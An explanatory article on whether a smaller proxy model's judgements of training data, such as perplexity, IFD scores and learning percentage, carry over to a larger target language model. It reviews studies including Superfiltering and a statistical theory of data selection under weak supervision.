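# Whether a weaker model's judgements of training data hold for a stronger model

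## How a small model selects training data for a larger one

Data selection means choosing which examples, or which whole data sets, to train a machine-learning model on. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often leave much of this choice to a second model that is smaller or cheaper to run. The model that selects the data is called the proxy model, and the larger model that then trains on the data is called the target model. This method works only if data that score well with the proxy are also good for the target.

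A proxy is usually both smaller and weaker than its target, but a model can be weaker without being smaller. For example, a model whose training stops early performs worse than the finished version, even though both have the same number of parameters (the values adjusted during training).

### Why developers select data, and what it costs

Developers can collect far more text than they want to train on. They filter it because training has a fixed amount of computation, and low-quality text uses as much of it as good text does. Reflection AI started from 245 billion web pages for Beam, its language model with 501 billion parameters, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. The ones in English or on technical subjects came to 111 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Removing near-duplicates cut this to 53 trillion, hand-written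 rules cut it to 19.5 trillion, and a final filter using small quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion.

The target model could score its own training data, but this takes a lot of compute. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) calculates how much compute several kinds of score take. Training on a text requires a forward pass, in which the model predicts the text piece by piece, and a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute. A score that needs only the forward pass therefore takes about a third of the compute of a training step. One such score is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a text, with lower values for text that is easier to predict. Scores that use the gradient, the direction in which an example would push the parameters, need both passes and take about as much compute as training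 on the example.

The developer must score every candidate but trains only on the ones kept. Suppose it keeps the best tenth of a pool. Scoring the pool by perplexity with the target, then training on that tenth, takes 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the computation needed to train on the whole pool. With gradient scores the total is 110%, which is more than training on everything without selection. If a proxy a tenth of the target's size does the scoring instead, the totals fall to roughly 13% and 20%, because computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

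Yin and Rush's experiments support this, at least for fine-tuning. They trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and always used a 7-billion-parameter model for the perplexity and gradient scores. When the trained model had 7 or 13 billion parameters, methods that need little compute, such as matching words against sample questions, gave better results for the same total compute. The perplexity and gradient scores began to do better only at 70 billion. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that the trained model must be about 5 times larger than the selecting one for perplexity to be worth the compute, and about 10 times larger for gradients. Those ratios are extrapolated from one family of models, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. Still, these scores seem to be worth the compute mainly when a much smaller model calculates them.

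### What selection looks like at each stage of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and the thing they select changes from one to the next.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Selecting the data means deciding which documents to keep and how much of each kind to include. Scoring documents with the larger model would take a lot of compute, and it isn't possible anyway because that model does not exist yet. Reflection had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, trained a small classifier on those labels, and used the classifier to rank the rest.

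Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions or problems paired with good responses. The pools are much smaller, so developers can judge examples one at a time. For Beam, an earlier version of the model produced the responses, and Reflection filtered them for correctness and quality.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model learns almost nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because there is no contrast between its attempts. Developers therefore select problems by pass rate, the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a report on a model with 12.7 billion parameters, describes a recipe that samples five attempts per problem and keeps the problems with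 one to four correct answers. The target model itself makes these attempts, just before its reinforcement learning begins. Using the target is safe but can be slow. Beam's median attempt during reinforcement learning, on tasks that included long pieces of software work, took about 12 minutes. Reflection cut a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million, and it defines difficulty as difficulty "for training a particular model".

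*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering all three stages, treats an example's quality as dependent on the objective, the model and how far that model's training has progressed. On that view, a small proxy model's score is an estimate of the example's quality for the larger model.

### Where the idea comes from

Using a model that needs little compute to choose data for one that needs more is older than language models. In 1994, David Lewis and Jason Catlett used a simple probabilistic classifier to pick examples for people to label, then used those examples to train a classifier that needed more compute. Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *Selection via Proxy*, brought the method to deep learning, with classifiers of images and product reviews.

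The best-known experiment in "Selection via Proxy" used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The target was ResNet164, a 164-layer image classifier, and the proxy was a 20-layer version of the same design. The researchers trained the proxy on all the images and counted how often it misclassified each image after classifying it correctly earlier in training. They then trained the target on only the half of the images with the most of these "forgetting events". The target's error did not rise significantly. The whole procedure, including training the proxy, took 2 hours and 20 minutes and was 1.6 times faster than training the target on all the data. Across their CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers could use proxies that trained more than 10 times faster than the target to remove up to 50% of the data without harming the target's final accuracy.

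The proxy was the worse classifier, with an error of 7.6% against about 5.1% for the target, but it still ranked images well. Coleman and colleagues found that rankings from networks of different depths were about as similar as rankings from two training runs of the same network. This is roughly the highest similarity possible, since a proxy can hardly be expected to match the target better than a second training run of the target would.

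Selection worked less well on other data sets. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, dropping a significant share of the data raised the final error, whether the proxy or the target was used to select it. On Amazon Review Full, where the task is to predict a review's star rating, selection with either model did no better than random selection. Because selection with the target also failed, the problem was the score, and a better-matched proxy would not have helped.

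It is unclear how far these results carry over to language models. Coleman and colleagues trained their proxies and targets on one fixed task with the same labelled data, and on CIFAR-10 the two differed in accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A language model's proxy may be tens of times smaller than its target and unable to do some of the tasks the target is meant for.

### Two ways to use a proxy

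The proxies described so far score single examples, and the developer keeps or drops each example based on its score. Developers can also use proxies to compare whole data sets. They train one small model on each of several candidate sets, compare the resulting models, and train the large model on the set that produced the best one. The sets usually represent different data recipes. A data recipe is the full procedure for producing a training set, including its sources, filters, removal of duplicates and proportions.

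Data teams at the leading AI companies routinely train small models on different data recipes to choose the data for a larger one, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can afford to train the full-size model on more than a handful of recipes. Reflection tested each proposed change to Beam's pretraining data on models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those in use for any one token) before moving to the target model, which has 23 billion. It accepted a change if models across these sizes reliably reached a given loss, or prediction error, with less computation. It found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

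Scoring lets a developer choose among billions of documents, but each score is a guess about the effect of training on that document. A small training run measures the actual effect, but only for a whole data set and only on a small model. Developers combine the two methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented pair of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers used small training runs to set the proportions of different topics in the web text. They then used classifier scores to choose which documents within each topic to drop and which to repeat, with the highest-scoring repeated up to seven times.

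### Measuring agreement

Rank correlation is the usual measure of whether two models agree about data. It compares two orderings of the same items and runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (reversed). Spearman's version, written rho, takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each item and computes

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² - 1))

for *n* items. Take ten training examples, which the proxy ranks from 1 to 10. The target gives the same order, except that the top two have changed places with the next two.

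| Example | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Target's rank | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Four examples have each moved two places, so the squared differences add up to 16. Rho is 1 - 96/990, or 0.90, which most people would call excellent agreement.

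Suppose the developer keeps the top 20%. The proxy picks A and B, but the target would have picked C and D. Overlap at a cut-off is the share of selected items that two models have in common, so here it is zero. If G and H had instead swapped places with I and J at the bottom of the list, rho would still be 0.90, but the overlap at 20% would be complete. Rho gives disagreements equal weight throughout the ranking, but selection depends on the order of items around the cut-off.

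Two unrelated rankings of the same data share 20% of their picks on average when each keeps the top 20%, and 90% when each keeps the top 90%. An overlap figure therefore means little without the cut-off, which determines how much overlap to expect by chance.

Researchers also report a rho of about 0.90 in their more successful studies. In *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix data sources, models with 30 million parameters ranked candidate mixtures much as models with 1 billion did, with a rho of 0.896. This is good evidence that researchers can use small runs to tell strong mixtures from weak ones, but it doesn't show whether they can use them to pick the best of several strong ones.

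### What has to be true

Written out, the argument for choosing a large model's data with a small one needs four premises:

1. The proxy and the target order the candidates alike.
2. They agree on the part of the order that the developer keeps.
3. The data that the target's own score prefers are the data that improve the target.
4. The improvement reaches the tasks that matter, including reasoning and unfamiliar tasks.

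Whether two models rank the data alike is the easiest of these to check, and the answer depends heavily on which models and which score are used. Reflection compared several small classifiers' rankings of about 100 documents with a judge model's reference ranking. Its own classifier, trained on a strong model's labels, reached a correlation (rho) of 0.88, while two widely used open classifiers built for much the same purpose reached 0.37 and 0.02. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence that proxies in general transfer across model sizes as limited and so far only empirical, with no theory of when they should transfer.

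The proxy and the target can rank training data in nearly the same order but select different parts of it, as the ten examples show. In reinforcement learning, their selections can differ even when the rankings are identical, because the developer keeps problems with middling pass rates and a stronger target has higher pass rates overall. The target may always solve a problem that the proxy solves in two attempts out of five.

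Data selection would depend on the premise about the target's own score even if computation were unlimited and no proxy were involved. The ImageNet and Amazon results count against that premise in some settings. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that data selected using a proxy sometimes produced a better target model than data selected using the target itself, so close agreement with the target is an imperfect measure of a proxy's quality. Training small models on whole data sets avoids part of this difficulty because it measures improvement directly instead of predicting it from a score, but the improvement still has to carry over to the larger model.

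As Yin and Rush note, selection methods commonly assume that the examples used to judge the data come from the same distribution as the final test tasks. This is false for many of the tasks a general-purpose model will be given. Reasoning poses a further problem for small training runs because, as Ettinger and colleagues warn, small models can score no better than chance on some tasks. A data set that would teach a large model to work through long proofs could look worthless in such a run, because a model that small would not show the benefit.

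## Agreement on how hard a response is to predict

Most of the direct evidence on whether two models rank data alike comes from supervised fine-tuning. Any language model can score how hard an example's response is to predict, so researchers can run a small model and a large one over the same examples and compare the rankings. The score depends only on how probable each word of the existing response is under the model, so a model may predict a worked proof quite well and still be unable to produce one.

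### Perplexity and the IFD score

A language model gives every token of a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a response *y* of *N* tokens to an instruction *x*, the perplexity is

PPL(*y* | *x*) = exp( -(1/*N*) × sum of log p(*y*_j | *x*, earlier tokens of *y*) )

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The quantity inside the exponential is the average loss per token, which is what training reduces. Perplexity also equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 4 therefore means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

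Suppose a model receives a four-token response without its instruction and gives the tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. When the model receives the instruction as well, the first probability rises to 1/2 and the others stay the same. The product is now 1/64 and the perplexity about 2.83. The instruction-following difficulty score, or IFD score, is the perplexity with the instruction divided by the perplexity without it:

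IFD = PPL(*y* | *x*) / PPL(*y*) = 2.83 / 4 = 0.71

A low score means that the instruction helped the model a lot in predicting the response, while a score close to 1 means that it helped little. Developers who select by IFD keep the examples with the highest scores, on the theory that the model still has to learn to follow these instructions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced the score because perplexity alone mixes up two things. A response can be hard to predict because the instruction is hard to follow, or just because the response is odd text, full of rare names or figures. They argue that a model has already learned most of its knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning data should be judged on the instruction-following part. Dividing by PPL(*y*) takes out the oddness. If the response above had perplexities ten times as high, 28.3 with the instruction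 and 40 without it, its IFD would still be 0.71. (The original version divided average losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities. That removes only some of the oddness: it gives 0.75 for the ordinary response and 0.91 for the odd one. Most later work divides perplexities.)

The score should nearly always be below 1, because extra context makes a text easier to predict. A score above 1 means the instruction made the response less predictable. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction and response don't belong together, and drop the example.

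This rule puts the most valued examples right next to the discarded ones. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, describe a response in which the instruction makes every token about 1% more probable. It would score about 0.99 and look like excellent training data, although no part of it really depends on the instruction. They also found that small differences in wording can change the score a lot. In one example, which asks for the average of four numbers, replacing "average" with "mean" made the IFD drop sharply.

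### GPT-2 as a proxy for LLaMA2

The 2023 paper called IFD "model-specific" and computed it with the model that was to be trained. If the score really were specific to each model, a proxy would be useless. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper on proxies in instruction tuning, tested whether a much weaker model would give the same ranking.

They scored three data sets with five models, ranging in size from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to LLaMA2-7B, the model they meant to fine-tune. Alpaca consists of 52,000 instructions with responses from an early OpenAI model. Alpaca-GPT4 has the same instructions with better responses from GPT-4. WizardLM 70k has harder instructions, which ChatGPT produced by elaborating simpler ones. Each row below compares a smaller model with LLaMA2-7B. The overlap columns are for selection by IFD.

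| Data set | Smaller model | Perplexity, rho | IFD, rho | Overlap, top 5% | Top 10% | Top 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 28% | 41% | 49% |
| | GPT-2-large (774M) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| | GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 27% | 40% | 49% |
| | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 38% | 51% | 59% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 24% | 40% | 51% |
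| | GPT-2-large (774M) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| | GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 33% | 52% | 62% |
| WizardLM 70k | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| | GPT-2-large (774M) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 44% | 58% | 65% |
| | GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 44% | 57% | 65% |
| | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 52% | 63% | 69% |

The rank correlations are good support for premise 1, that the proxy and the target order the candidates alike. They run from 0.73 to 0.86 for perplexity and from 0.68 to 0.89 for IFD, even though GPT-2 is more than 50 times smaller than LLaMA2-7B. Perplexities differ widely between the models and are lower for stronger ones, while IFD scores cover a similar range for all of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the rankings agree because all these models were trained on much the same text. Size is not the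 only factor, since GPT-Neo agrees with LLaMA2-7B better than the slightly larger GPT-2-XL does in every column.

### Agreement on the examples to keep

The overlaps give much weaker support to premise 2, that the two models agree on the part of the ranking the developer keeps. Each model's top 5% of Alpaca contains 2,600 examples. GPT-2's and LLaMA2-7B's selections share about 730, compared with 130 expected by chance. So GPT-2's scores carry information about LLaMA2-7B's, but LLaMA2-7B would have left out nearly three quarters of the examples GPT-2 selects. Li and colleagues call the overlap substantial and point out that it grows with the cut-off. Chance explains some of this growth, because the overlap expected by chance also rises, from 5% to 15%.

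On Alpaca-GPT4, GPT-2-XL's IFD scores have a higher rank correlation with LLaMA2-7B's than GPT-2's scores do, 0.82 against 0.79. But the data GPT-2-XL selects overlaps less with LLaMA2-7B's selection at every cut-off. A developer who chose between these two proxies by rank correlation would therefore get the one whose selection is less like the target's.

If GPT-2's and LLaMA2-7B's scores on this data set followed a joint normal distribution with the same rank correlation, the two models would share about half of their top 5%. They share only 24%, so agreement on this data set is much weaker at the top of the ranking than the correlation suggests. On WizardLM the overlap is 42%, which is much closer to what the correlation suggests.

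The kinds of task in the data offer a possible explanation. Li and colleagues counted the main verb-noun pairs in the instructions in the top and bottom 5% of the Alpaca ranking. With both models, the most common pair was "write story" in the top 5% (119 times with LLaMA2-7B and 117 with GPT-2) and "rewrite sentence" in the bottom 5% (140 and 124 times). So both models give open-ended writing a higher IFD than sentence editing, and that alone would produce a fairly high correlation over the whole data set. Agreement on the kind of task doesn't help with choosing among several hundred requests for stories, which a strict cut-off requires.

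*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) compared the perplexity of 18 language models on computer code. Shell scripts had the highest perplexity of any programming language with every model, and Java was consistently low. The exact ranking of the languages varied between models, but related models agreed more closely than unrelated ones.

### What GPT-2's selection did for the target

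Li and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B on the 5%, 10% or 15% of each Alpaca data set that GPT-2 ranked highest. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 218 test instructions with those of a model trained on the full set. The researchers computed a winning score by subtracting losses from wins, dividing by the number of instructions and adding 1. A score above 1 means the model trained on the selected data won more often than it lost.

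All twelve scores were above 1, ranging from 1.07 to 1.19 on Alpaca and from 1.01 to 1.08 on Alpaca-GPT4, where the responses were better to begin with. Same-sized random subsets of Alpaca scored 0.94 to 0.98 with the 7B model. Human judges compared 7B models trained on 5% and on 100% of the data. They preferred the model trained on 5% by 50 to 32 on Alpaca and by 49 to 46 on Alpaca-GPT4.

Agreement between models is of little use if the score itself is bad for selecting data. On Alpaca, GPT-2's perplexities correlate with LLaMA2-7B's at 0.73, which is higher than the correlation between the two models' IFD scores. But selecting 5% of Alpaca by GPT-2's perplexity gave a winning score of only 0.26, far below that of random selection.

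LLaMA2-7B did best when trained on data that it had ranked itself by IFD, scoring between 1.29 and 1.33, ahead of every smaller proxy at all three cut-offs. In direct comparisons, the models trained on GPT-2's selection lost to those trained on LLaMA2-7B's, with winning scores of 0.85, 0.76 and 0.93. Using the proxy therefore lowered quality here, although its selection still beat the full data set, perhaps because many different subsets of a repetitive data set are good enough. GPT-2 took 8 minutes to score the data, while LLaMA2-7B took 161.

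The differences among the small proxies are harder to interpret. GPT-Neo's selections overlap more with LLaMA2-7B's than GPT-2's do, but the 5% of the data that GPT-Neo selected scored 1.10, against 1.13 for GPT-2's 5%. The test set has only 218 instructions, so a gap this small means little.

Li and colleagues caution that weak models may judge difficulty much as strong ones do but may still differ from them in "reasoning and generalization". Their tests give little evidence on whether this matters for selection. The data were mostly everyday requests to write, list, edit and classify. The four standard tests they used, ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, have a model pick among given answers, so it never has to work through a long solution. Average scores on these tests rose with GPT-2's selection. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, the 7B model did worse than with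 the full data in five of six cases, while the 13B model did better in all six. These results show that GPT-2's selection did no general harm. To learn whether GPT-2 can rank worked solutions to problems far beyond its ability, the researchers would have needed to compare the two models' rankings of such solutions separately, and then test the trained model on similar problems.

### Learning percentage: how quickly a model learns an example

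Perplexity and IFD, as used in Superfiltering, come from a model that has not trained on the data. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, measure difficulty during training instead. They fine-tune the proxy on the whole data set, usually for three passes, and record each example's perplexity after every pass. The learning percentage after the first pass is

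LP(1) = (*P*_0 - *P*_1) / (*P*_0 - *P*_n)

where *P*_0 is the perplexity before training, *P*_1 the perplexity after one pass and *P*_n the perplexity at the end. An example that goes from 10 to 6 to 5 has a learning percentage of 4/5, or 80%, and counts as easy. One that goes from 10 to 8 to 5 has a learning percentage of 40% and counts as hard. The researchers group the data by topic and keep the hardest examples in each group, so that the selection stays varied. They tested this on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people.

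Hard examples made better training data. For OPT-2.7B, from an older Meta model family, training on the hardest third of Dolly gave a win rate against the full-data model that was 10 points higher than training on the middle third and 23 points higher than training on the easiest third. The easiest third was worse than a random third for every model.

Mekala and colleagues tested transfer by having smaller OPT models select Alpaca data for OPT-13B. When a model with 350 million parameters selected the data, OPT-13B's average win rate was only 1.4 points lower than when it selected its own. Results improved as the selecting model grew to 2.7 billion parameters, where they matched those from OPT-13B's own selection, and then levelled off. In the Llama-2 family, the 13B model's win rate was 4 points higher when it trained on the 10% of Alpaca selected by the 7B model than when it trained on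 its own selection. Each win rate is based on 805 test instructions and has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the 4-point lead could be due to chance.

The agreement behind these results looks much like that in Superfiltering. Mekala and colleagues report Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It is the share of pairs that two models order alike minus the share they order differently. On Alpaca, tau between the proxy and OPT-13B rises steadily with the proxy's size, from 0.52 at 350 million parameters to 0.69 at 6.7 billion. A tau of 0.52 means that the models order 76% of pairs alike, and it corresponds to a Spearman's rho of about 0.7. Between Llama-2 7B and 13B, tau is 0.78. Overlap again shrinks as the cut-off gets stricter, and the researchers recommend a proxy of at least 2.7 billion parameters when a developer keeps only a small share of the data.

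The method needs more computation than IFD because the proxy has to train on the data. Mekala and colleagues therefore tried a shortcut that divides by *P*_0 and needs only one pass. The shortcut's ranking correlated only moderately with the original method's (tau between 0.53 and 0.64), but its selections did as well or better in most comparisons.

They also read 250 of the hardest examples, as ranked by Llama-2 7B, and found that six (2.4%) were faulty. By comparison, volunteers who cleaned Alpaca by hand removed 0.47% of it. Responses in the hardest 1% averaged 547 characters, compared with 270 for the whole set.

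### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA2 from 2023, so the 2024 correlations are between models that are now both old. Newer studies mostly report how well the selected data work, not the rankings themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) reran Superfiltering on LLaMA2-7B and 13B and found it was still a strong baseline.

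Fu and colleagues trained two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 that GPT-2 selected by IFD. They also trained them on a random 5% and on the 5% with the longest responses. The table gives the average over eight tests and the results on two reasoning tests, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and BBH (23 tasks that often need several steps).

| Target | Training data | GSM8K | BBH | Average of eight tests |
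| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 32.8 | 43.9 | 42.2 |
| | Random 5% | 30.7 | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| | Longest 5% | 51.3 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| | GPT-2's top 5% by IFD | 51.6 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All | 77.1 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| | Random 5% | 33.1 | 53.3 | 49.7 |
| | Longest 5% | 84.6 | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| | GPT-2's top 5% by IFD | 86.5 | 53.8 | 56.8 |

Although GPT-2 is seven years old, its selection still beats both the full data and a random sample. But picking the longest responses, which requires no model, works just as well on average. If difficult examples tend to be long, the earlier correlations between small and large models' difficulty scores may exist partly because both scores track length. A refined version of IFD that ignores uninformative tokens and favours stable scores did slightly better than picking by length, with averages of up to 47.7 for Llama and 57.6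 for Qwen.

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, tested another small-model method, SmallToLarge, which tracks each example's loss while a small model trains. They compared it with GRAPE, which favours examples that are likely under the target model, and limited each method to 100 training examples. On Qwen 3 8B, the two methods had similar win rates, 14.8% for SmallToLarge and 15.6% for GRAPE, compared with 12.0% for random examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, every win rate was below 1%, too low to separate the methods.

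Several newer projects choose a proxy from the target's family. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2025) uses Qwen3-0.6B to compute IFD scores for Qwen3-8B, on the hypothesis that models in the same family agree more about difficulty. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) warns that selecting data with one model and training another can lower the win rate. Using a gradient-based score instead, *SPICE* (2026) found that LLaMA2-7B selected data for Qwen2-7B less well than Qwen2-7B did for itself, while small proxies from the target's family worked even for targets of 70 billion parameters. This fits with GPT-Neo's lead over GPT-2-XL, since a proxy's family and training data can matter as much as its size.

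### Reasoning tests and reasoning data

The GSM8K results above may overstate the gains in reasoning, because the scores vary by a suspiciously large amount. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 77 when trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4, 33 on a random 5% of it and 87 on GPT-2's selection. A few thousand general instructions are unlikely to teach or erase that much arithmetic. More likely, the selections changed how fully the model wrote out its working, or whether it gave its answer in the format the test requires.

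In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) used Superfiltering to select 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 and of WizardLM, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on each selection, with mixed results. An AI judge preferred the resulting models to the full-data ones in all four cases, with winning scores from 1.19 to 1.29. But of the eight results on GSM8K and BBH, four rose and four fell, so a judge's preference for a model's answers is poor evidence that the model's reasoning improved. The largest drop on BBH, from 40.9 to 35.5, was for Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca-GPT4, the same model and data for which Fu and colleagues found a gain. The two teams kept different shares of the data and scored BBH differently, which may explain the conflict.

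Han and Huang also tested whether difficult examples are useful as demonstrations placed before a related task. They ranked the examples in Alpaca-GPT4 by IFD and by how much each helped as a demonstration. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.39, but their top tenths overlapped by 10.1%, about what chance would give.

The most discouraging evidence comes from a larger and more varied pool. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used IFD to select 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has a million examples from 16 sources, including mathematics and programming, and compared them with five random selections of the same size. On both GSM8K and BBH, the IFD selection did worse than all five random ones, for both Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B. Its average over all tests was 55.1 for Qwen2-7B, against 57.0 to 59.3 for the random selections, and 48.7 for Llama3-8B,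 against 51.6 to 54.0. A mismatched proxy cannot explain these results, because the target model computed the IFD scores itself, using the original version that divides losses.

The IFD selection was biased toward very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens. A short instruction gives a model little help in predicting a long response, so a high score may reflect the instruction's brevity more than difficulty. Selecting long examples from each topic group worked better for Llama3-8B, with an average of 56.2, but no better than random selection for Qwen2-7B.

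On this pool, a proxy that reproduced the target's IFD ranking perfectly would have made the training data worse. The pool is also more like the data developers use for reasoning than Alpaca is, but its examples average only 354 tokens, far shorter than the worked solutions that reasoning models now train on. GPT-2 and LLaMA2 agree closely on requests for stories and lists, but this is weak evidence that a small model's difficulty scores will hold for those solutions.

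## Whether copying the larger model's choices is the right aim

Premise 3 is that the data selected by the target model's own score are the data that improve it. Some of the evidence counts against this. Training on GPT-2's selection from Alpaca gave better results than training on the full data set, even though that selection overlapped little with LLaMA2-7B's. Llama-2 13B also did at least as well when trained on the 7B model's selection as on its own.

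A result like this may mean that many subsets of the pool are about equally good, so it hardly matters which model chooses. It may instead mean that the target's own scores are a poor guide, so departing from them does no harm and may even help. Comparison with random subsets helps to distinguish these explanations. If most subsets are equally good, random ones will do about as well as either model's selection. If random subsets do clearly worse, the weak model's scores identify useful examples, whether or not the target would have picked the same ones.

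### A theory of selection with a weak model

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, studied the question with models simple enough to analyse exactly. Their problem is to decide which examples are worth paying people to label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a large pool of examples without labels, such as images.
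2. Train a surrogate model (their term for the proxy) on a small, separate set of labelled examples. For each example in the pool, it gives a probability *p* that the label is "yes".
3. Select each example with a probability that depends on how uncertain the surrogate is about it.
4. Label the selected examples and fit the final model to them.

In their experiments the selection probability is

π = min(1, *c* × (*p*(1 - *p*))^α)

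The constant *c* sets how many examples are selected. The term *p*(1 - *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5, so a positive α favours hard examples, a negative α favours easy ones, and α = 0 gives random selection. With α = 0.5, an image that the surrogate gives a probability of 50% is five times as likely to be selected as one it gives 99%. With α = 2, it is more than 600 times as likely.

Favouring hard examples makes the selected data unrepresentative of the pool. The usual remedy is to reweight the examples by multiplying each one's loss by 1/π during training, where π is its probability of being selected. An example that had a 10% chance of selection then counts ten times, to make up for the similar ones left out. Non-reweighted selection counts every selected example once.

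Most earlier theory assumed reweighting, but Kolossov and colleagues proved that it can be far worse than selection without reweighting. They explain this by the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. When it rises steeply, noise in the data shifts the fitted parameters only a little. Reweighting keeps the average curvature the same as in the full pool, while selection without reweighting can raise it by including more examples that tightly constrain the parameters.

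Fitting a line through the origin to noisy points shows how this works. Points far from the origin determine the slope much better than points close to it. A non-reweighted scheme keeps the farthest points and gives them full weight. A reweighted scheme also picks far points more often, but then gives them less weight because they were more likely to be picked, which loses much of the benefit of picking them. If the points are spread evenly and the developer keeps a tenth of them, the best non-reweighted scheme has about half the squared error of the best reweighted one. In a more uneven example the gap is a factor of 30, and Kolossov and colleagues proved that it can be arbitrarily large.

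This depends on the same line fitting both the near and far points. If the true relationship bends, the far points give a different slope from the near ones, and collecting more far points won't correct the difference.

### Selected data against the full pool

The real data came from KITTI-360, a set of images from a camera on a moving car. The task was to tell whether an image showed another car. An existing image network turned each image into 2,048 numbers. The surrogate and the final model were both logistic regressions (linear classifiers that output probabilities) on those numbers. The pool held 34,345 images. Each surrogate was trained on a separate set of about 1,500, 7,400 or 14,700 images (4%, 21% or 43% of the pool's size).

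When the weakest surrogate was used to select images, with a preference for hard ones, the final model did better than one trained on the whole pool as long as the selection kept more than about 40% of it. In simulations with a perfect surrogate, training on 40% of the data gave nearly the same error as training on all of it. In slides for a talk on this work, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2024) show a case in which training on 35% of the data matches training on the full set, and training on 60% beats it.

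Surprisingly, a subset can beat the pool that contains it. According to the theory, this can happen when the final model has the wrong form for the data, as a linear classifier of street scenes surely does. Every example adds some information about the parameters and some noise. When the form is wrong, some examples can add more noise than information, and the model does better without them. When the form is right, the information always outweighs the noise, and selection without reweighting cannot beat the full pool. Information from the surrogate's own training data doesn't explain the result, because 60% of the pool plus the weakest surrogate's 1,500 images is still less than two thirds of the labels.

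The selection rule mattered more as fewer examples were kept. When Kolossov and colleagues kept less than 30% of the driving images, a mild preference for hard examples (α = 0.5) did much better than a strong preference or taking only the hardest. In simulations with few examples per parameter, favouring easy examples was generally best.

### When a stronger surrogate does worse

In the simulations, results declined only gradually as the surrogate got worse. In one setting, the surrogate had trained on a sample about a fifth of the pool's size, and training on a selected 60% of the data still beat using the full pool. On the full driving pool, the surrogate's strength made no difference.

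Surprisingly, with a pool a tenth as large (3,434 images for 2,048 parameters), the weakest surrogate led to a better final model than the medium and strong ones, although the strong one had trained on four times as many images as the pool contained.

The theory suggests a reason. The selection rule treats the surrogate's probabilities as exact, but they are only estimates. Suppose they could be wrong by 10 percentage points. A cautious developer would plan for the worst case by treating each example as being as uncertain as that range allows. Say the surrogate gives image A a probability of 5% and image B 40%. If these are treated as exact, with α = 0.5, B is 2.2 times as likely to be selected as A. The cautious developer treats them as 15% and 50%, which makes B only 1.4 times as likely. The cautious rule therefore spreads the selection more evenly. A surrogate trained on few images may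 give less extreme probabilities, and so come close to the cautious rule by accident.

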